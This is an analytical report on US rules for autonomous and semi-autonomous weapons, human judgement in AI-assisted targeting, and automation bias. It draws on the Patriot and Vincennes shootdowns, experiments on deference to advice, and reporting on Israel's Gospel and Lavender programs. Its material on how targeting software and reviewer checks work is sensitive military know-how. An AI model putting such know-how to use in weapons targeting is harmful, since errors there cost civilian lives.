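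Other parts of the directive make that reading unlikely. Both versions allow a semi-autonomous weapon's software to identify and track potential targets, cue them to an operator (draw the operator's attention to them), rank selected targets and decide when to fire, as long as a person keeps control over "the decision to select" the targets. This list would make little sense if an operator could never select a target that software had found. An operator who accepts a cue has therefore selected the target in the directive's sense, even if the operator only approved a proposal.

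The department's account of the revision also suggests that the revision wasn't meant to move target selection from people to software. In an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the policy as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

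The directive sets some conditions that affect how well an operator can judge a cue. The weapon's interface must let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" and show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources, and the armed services must certify that operators have had training. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision, list evidence to examine or require operators to look for reasons to reject a cue. Sharkey considers it unacceptable for a program to pick the target and a person merely to approve it, but the directive puts that arrangement in the same category as an operator finding the target unaided.

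The definition of "operator" also fits some targeting work badly. A headquarters reviewer may operate neither a platform nor a weapon. The pilot who receives a building's coordinates operates both, but may know little about why the building is on the target list. The directive doesn't specify which of them has selected the building.

### Two missile shots and a planning program

Suppose that an operator watching drone video notices a rocket launcher, decides to attack it and fires a missile that homes in on it. The missile is semi-autonomous, because it steers itself but the operator selected the launcher. The directive applies, so the missile has to go through realistic testing and a legal review. It doesn't need the extra approval by senior officials that some weapons do, provided that it has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself.

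Suppose that software in the missile's control unit scans the same video, draws a box around the launcher and prompts the operator to decide whether to fire. The operator looks for three seconds and accepts. Cueing is on the list of permitted functions, so the missile is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Both would also be true if the operator had spent ten minutes checking for civilians.

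The program that proposes the bakery to reviewers at a headquarters doesn't control a weapon. The 2023 directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't cover this program or require a senior review of it. The 2012 version had no such general exclusion, but it covered only weapon systems, so it probably didn't cover the program either. The directive may well apply to the guided bomb that later hits the bakery, but testing the bomb would not reveal why the program proposed the bakery.

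If the operator instead sends the missile to search the woods and attack any rocket launcher that its sensor recognises, the operator has chosen a type of target and an area, and the missile selects the particular launcher.

| Case | Does the directive apply? | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator finds the launcher and fires | Yes | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Software proposes the launcher and the operator accepts | Yes | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
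| Planning program proposes the bakery to a headquarters | No | None | No |
| Missile searches the woods and picks a launcher | Yes | Autonomous weapon | Yes |

The searching missile would need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before the forces receive it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, such as guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, not on people.

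The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause in the 2012 version made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 version drops that exception, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

As with the Patriot air-defence system, the hardware alone may not show which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Used this way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive requires senior review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous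 modes, unless an exemption applies, so the department has to decide which modes it intends the drone to have.

The planning program raises a similar question about where a weapon system ends. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. If the army connected the program to a launcher, so that accepting a proposal also aimed the rockets, the program might count as part of a weapon system. It still wouldn't need senior review, because a person would accept each target. But it would have to meet the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training, all of which affect whether a reviewer can catch a false proposal.

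Outside the directive, the program is still subject to the law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, and to the Pentagon's general AI principles of 2020, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for methods that staff can audit. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its own guidelines closely.

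### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, which Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains as an informed decision by an accountable person before force is used. A commander can make that decision before anyone launches the weapon. Officials and commentators often say that US policy requires a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each attack before it happens, but Horowitz calls this a myth. The phrase doesn't appear in the directive, and Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, says the omission was intentional.

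One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it engages them by itself, without anyone approving each missile as a target. Horowitz counts two human judgements here, the commander's authorisation to use the gun and the operator's decision to change modes.

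Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile, fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses a vision algorithm to search for an aircraft. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that this is also true of existing radar-guided missiles, and that the main difference is a smarter sensor. The US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't have.

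This account of what the directive requires is convincing, and it also shows that the central rule settles little about particular targets. A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force by sending an aircraft to attack enemy bombers, without anyone selecting a particular bomber. Horowitz's examples are mostly missiles and aircraft, which are easier to recognise than human fighters or hidden weapons stores. Horowitz accepts that recognising targets is harder on the ground, and hardest when a system has to judge whether a person is a combatant. Reviewing a list of houses at a headquarters is much more like those hard cases than like using the Phalanx.

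### What Human Rights Watch objects to

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. It mainly objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. Just Security summarises the reason the US mission to the United Nations gave in 2016, which is that the right level depends on the circumstances in which the weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to set one level for both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but someone still has to set the level for each use. For autonomous weapons, the senior officials have to check it during their review. Semi-autonomous weapons skip that review, which leaves the decision to the armed services and the ordinary process for buying weapons.

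Human Rights Watch also objects to the deletion of several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the word had caused confusion about how control differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch wants to keep the word because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical ability to stop a weapon. The difference matters in target approval because a reviewer who can cancel a strike has some control over it, but may have too little information to judge it.

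Human Rights Watch also points to weaker wording in the 2023 text. In the 2012 text, testing was meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while in the 2023 text it is meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. It is also unclear how often the senior review has taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on those that target people and on any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control.

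### The 2026 review and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which could change the answers for both the missile and the planning program.

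A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire. He asked about autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and about "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 directive doesn't cover those recommendations when they come from software outside a weapon system. To answer that part of his question, the Pentagon would have to extend the directive or point to other rules.

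Just Security raised two more problems for the update to solve. In the first, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander's selection ended when the formation broke up. The second problem is where the directive would place AI agents that propose whole courses of action to a commander. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to rule out an agent that only gives advice. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers an agent that also assigns drones to targets and sends the orders.

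In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgement. This is stronger than the directive's central rule, which requires only that weapons be designed to allow it.

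The draft lists what systems must provide but doesn't define human judgement in one sentence. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and they must receive enough data to monitor it. The system must also keep records of its target selection data and logic. Those records could help an investigator find out why a program proposed a civilian building. They wouldn't show how carefully the reviewer considered the proposal unless the Pentagon also recorded what the reviewer looked at and for how long.

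The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a store of data on failures and near misses. Much of its text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department. In the summer of 2026 Liang said the Senate draft's path through Congress was uncertain. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

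### The line that Anthropic drew

Some of the interest in Congress followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company.

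Anthropic's limit on weapons excluded systems that select and attack targets without a person, but not the use of its models to recommend targets that a person then approves. This limit roughly matches the directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, although the directive has no separate category for "fully" autonomous weapons.

The government holds that a supplier should not be able to enforce such a line. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to temporary exceptions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the contract clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum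 leaves the limits on military AI to law and government policy, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping to them. The government's argument is about who should set the limits, so it would apply wherever Anthropic had drawn the line.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, who researches international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that Anthropic's red line may be ethically valuable but seems to rely on a person's authorisation as the central safeguard. A person can authorise an attack without being able to judge whether it is lawful. For instance, whether a civilian has lost protection by joining the fighting depends on what that person is doing at the time and in what circumstances. Software that produces ready-made targets leaves out data it classes as irrelevant. Villar thinks the reviewer then lacks the context needed for a legal judgement, so such systems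 can undermine human judgement much as autonomous weapons do.

Villar objects to only some of the software that helps with targeting. A program that only displays the information it has gathered leaves people to work out who or what is a lawful target. On this view, a map of the lorries' movements would be acceptable but a message labelling the bakery an ammunition store would be suspect, though Anthropic's line allows both.

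Villar is right that a person's authorisation doesn't prove that they made a judgement, but it is less clear that a ready-made target prevents them from making one. A reviewer who has the original data, a drone to watch the bakery and a day to use it can recover much of the context, while one with a single image and forty more proposals waiting probably can't. Villar also argues that armies use these systems to make controversial technology acceptable to the public. That may be part of the reason, but the wish to find thousands of targets a day would be enough to explain their use. Villar bases the argument about judgement on how the software handles information, and doesn't measure how often reviewers accept false proposals.

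## Automation bias in Patriot missile crews and in experiments

Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's wrong answer, though mostly in laboratories and surveys. Evidence from war comes from a few accidents that investigators studied closely. Two happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

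### The Tornado and the F-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

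The crew's one quick check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a military aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio signal. The battery sent the signal and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

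The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

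This is a less clear case of automation bias than it first appears, because Amoroso and colleagues' definition requires that warning signs or contrary information be available. The Patriot crew had very little of either, and the one check they made agreed with the software.

They did have a general reason for doubt, because there were so few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate produces false targets, for the same reason that a good program can flag mostly innocent houses in a town with few weapons stores. US Patriot units fired at eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were the Tornado and the F-18, which were destroyed.

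A Patriot missile shot down the F-18 in early April, after commanders had tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check a track before a launch. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired once it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit the F-18.

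Nobody approved that target in any ordinary sense. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, so an order to get ready had the effect of an order to attack. The army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and based on hindsight.

### What the investigators blamed

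The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the board wanted operators to have more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

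John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews after a general complained of their "absolute trust in automation". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he attributes automation bias to the operators but traces it to decisions other people had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses. The army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them in what its own inquiry called "rote drills" rather than in judgement. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in following the wider air picture had also weakened because they had trained mainly against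 ballistic missiles for twelve years.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives the crews an even smaller role in the shootdowns, arguing that the army and its contractor did not seek operators' feedback until the software was nearly finished, too late to change the basic design. More experienced operators probably couldn't have reduced the risk much, because the IFF failures left them too little time and information to overrule the system. That seems right for the Tornado but is less convincing for the F-18, where someone who understood the automatic mode could have given a different order.

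### The USS Vincennes

Crews can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew had to work out what it was.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the errors from the ship's data tapes. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The sailor reading IFF codes selected the airliner on the display but left the receiver pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The receiver probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the sailor announced that the contact was an Iranian F-14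 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time. The air-warfare officer advising the captain passed on the report without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. The captain decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

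The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs was less sure that the altitude mattered so much, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and hadn't answered warnings.

Navy medical staff explained the false reports as "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort the evidence to fit an attack they already expect. Ding cites later work that instead attributes the reports to information overload and awkward displays. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, and the smaller ones showed it only as a number, so operators had to compare readings during a battle to tell whether it was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project in the 1970s, told Ding he had argued for an indicator of altitude change until he was screaming at his boss.

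The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves a machine proposing a target. The air-warfare officer accepted a colleague's conclusion even though the evidence was available, much as a reviewer might accept a program's conclusion. When a person proposes a target, a commander can question them, as with the analyst and the bakery, but this helps only if the commander does so.

### Cadets, civilians and friendly aircraft

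Researchers can measure how often people defer to a machine by running experiments in which the machine is wrong at chosen times. This rate can't be worked out from accidents, because nobody investigates all the occasions when a crew rightly ignored an alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. Michael Horowitz is the former official whose office revised the US directive on autonomous weapons. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

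After answering, most participants received advice. The researchers described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. For the main comparison, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

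| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates control for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. They are about twice as high as the figures above them because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They probably still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not be misled by bad advice. If participants were right as often before the advice as they had been in practice, wrong advice led cadets to change about one in ten of their correct answers and the public to change about a third.

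Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may also have been better at the task. A score of 52% with two possible answers is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadet survey from 2025, when many more people had used AI.

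Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. In this task, at least, people deferred to advice in general and not especially to machines. That supports the objection that commanders have always approved targets proposed by other people, and would be just as prone to defer to their staff as to software.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An army that assures its reviewers that a program is thoroughly tested could therefore lead them to defer to it more than they should.

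The public sample came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, did the same task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. However, very few people in the study knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

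### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred far more in a study by Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, students in a laboratory and people online imagined operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

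Participants changed their answers in most cases when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, about the same as guessing. The researchers had shown them pictures of the suffering that drone strikes cause and asked them to take the task seriously, so indifference is probably not the main explanation.

The contrast with the cadets may be due more to the task than to the people. Holbrook's participants were relying on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. They had nothing to check the robot against and no reason to think it was answering at random. The cadets could still compare the aircraft with a guide. A reviewer with only a score and one overhead image of a house is closer to Holbrook's participants, while one who can send a drone to look can get better evidence than either group had.

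### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in aviation research in the 1990s. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been present.

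That study had no group flying without the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight task. The gauges were always right, and half of the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

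The first of those results is among the most worrying for targeting. When the aid gave no alert, the students missed problems that they would almost certainly have noticed without the aid. A reviewer could miss civilians in the same way when the screen shows none. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of error, because their participants never had to notice anything the adviser had left out.

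Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea to missile control. *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) discusses an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, where the operator must quickly choose which one to send to a new target. Operators chose less accurately when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Because they were choosing which weapon to use, the result is weaker evidence of whether people would notice that a target was civilian.

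### Why people defer

The best-supported explanation for automation bias is that people look for less evidence once a machine has given them an answer, which can save effort. The students with the aid had the same reliable gauges as everyone else, so the difference in what they missed must have come from how they used the gauges. The pilots also had instruments that contradicted the alarm. Showing a reviewer a second image may therefore achieve little if the software's proposal has already made the matter seem settled.

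Anchoring on a first suggestion is a separate process, because it can happen even when a person looks at the evidence. The cadet and drone experiments provide little evidence about it, because participants answered before they saw any advice, and those who switched were giving up a view they had already formed. A reviewer who sees the label "ammunition store" before looking at the building may never form an independent view, so these experiments could underestimate how far reviewers defer.

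The military cases most strongly suggest time pressure as the explanation. The Patriot crew had a minute and the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four. The experiments support this explanation less well. Kahn and colleagues used limits of seven and ten seconds, but also varied how much of the aircraft people could see, so the effect of time alone is hard to isolate. Holbrook's participants saw the images too briefly to remember them well, which isn't the same as having too little time to decide. More time wouldn't have helped the Patriot crew much without new information, but it probably would have brought some, since the software was about to change its classification.

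People also trust automation more when it has been accurate. A review by Lyell and Coiera, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hawley describes a similar pattern across the army, which congratulated itself after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War and came to rely on the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

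Reviewers could approve more false targets after a program becomes more accurate, if they check its proposals less carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 proposals are false and reviewers catch 90% of those, so 2 get through. If an improved program makes only 5 false proposals in every 100, but the reviewers relax and catch only 40% of them, 3 get through. A better program will often still be safer, but an army can't judge that from the program's accuracy alone.

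Finally, people may make less effort if they feel that someone or something else is responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Other experiments by the same group found that two people working together were as likely to make these errors as one person alone. Each person may have left the checking to the other, though the experiments don't prove this. On the *Vincennes*, the air-warfare officer relied on the crew's reports, and the captain relied on the officer. Having a second person sign a target list may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

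### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machines that are right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

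Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, so cadets received advice in about 524 easier rounds. The published percentages for cadets are shares of 516 rounds, so they seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice was correct in about half of those, or 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, which means that almost nobody who received correct advice switched to follow it. But most cadets could do the task, and many must have been right already and had nothing to change. The true rate of aversion could be far lower, and the published percentages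 don't show which error was more common.

The paper also gives the *Vincennes* as an example of aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official record doesn't support this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. They did misread Aegis's altitude data and attach the wrong IFF code to the airliner.

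A better military example is the order the US Air Force gave after a Patriot battery shot down the F-18. It barred the batteries from firing without the Air Force's specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm because no more missiles came, but in an attack it could have led to the deaths of the people the batteries were there to protect.

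The balance is different for most buildings that a program proposes as targets. A reviewer who wrongly rejects an ammunition store can usually get more information and look again the next day, but nobody can reverse an attack on a bakery. This is a good reason to accept some algorithm aversion in exchange for fewer false approvals. The aversion still matters, though, because reviewers who distrust everything the program reports may also dismiss a correct warning that there are children in the building.

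### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Judging the evidence before seeing a machine's answer is closer to selecting a target, while seeing the answer first is more like approving one. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for signs of disease in X-rays, seeing an AI's findings from the start in one arrangement and only after recording a provisional answer in the other.

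Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, as anchoring would predict. This was true both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they avoided some bad advice but also rejected some good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had become attached to the answer they had committed to. Answering first did not lengthen the task, which weakens one practical objection to the arrangement.

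Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a clearer benefit in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these groups relied less on wrong suggestions than participants who were shown the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

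These results suggest that people decide differently when they approve a suggestion than when they judge independently, even with the same evidence. That makes it harder to treat a reviewer's acceptance as equivalent to an analyst's own conclusion. But judging first is still very different from selecting a target, because someone else chose which X-rays the radiologists would look at, as a program chooses which buildings reach a reviewer. The analyst who found the bakery began with lorries and could have found another building or no target at all. None of these experiments compares people who search for targets themselves with people who review a program's list.

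### What changes with trained staff

The experiments differ from a targeting headquarters in ways that could make them overstate or understate automation bias there. The cadets, who were future officers rather than experienced targeting staff, volunteered for a survey that took about 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. A real reviewer has training, colleagues and a reason to fear killing the wrong people, but may also be ten hours into a shift and have a commander who wants more targets. In the cadet and drone experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. A program in use may be wrong much less often, and a reviewer who has seen months of correct proposals could stop checking them.

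Professional experience can reduce automation bias without eliminating it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were reading familiar kinds of images, whereas a targeting reviewer may have to judge a person's role in an armed group from phone records.

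Some evidence comes from Patriot crews using their own equipment. After 2003 the army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred during tests of new software, particularly when crews faced an unexpected situation that they hadn't trained for.

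## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two Israeli programs, the Gospel and Lavender, are the subject of the most detailed public claims about soldiers approving targets that software proposed. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be fighters. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used both in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages.

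Much of the public account comes from the independent online publication +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. Their sources are anonymous current and former Israeli intelligence staff. The IDF acknowledges both tools but disputes the account of how its staff used them. Andersin (2025) warns in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that the reporting is very limited and difficult to verify.

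### The Gospel

In earlier wars in Gaza the Israeli air force ran out of targets within weeks. In 2019 the army set up a directorate of several hundred officers and soldiers to build a bank of targets in advance. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the directorate's staff combine drone footage, intercepted communications and data on how people and groups move, and the Gospel reportedly uses this material to locate militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day".

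+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of the intelligence services. They said the Gospel's proposals include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. One who had worked in the new directorate said staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looks at each target before an attack but needn't spend long on it.

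The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked between 100 and 125 a day. The Gospel probably helped make the faster pace possible, but nobody has published how many of the 15,000 targets it proposed. The army also changed what it was willing to attack. By its own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that +972's sources said includes high-rises and public buildings. People can find reasons to attack such buildings without software. One former official said that Hamas has something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can find a way.

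### Lavender, from data to strike

The main source on Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill. The officers said the program analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

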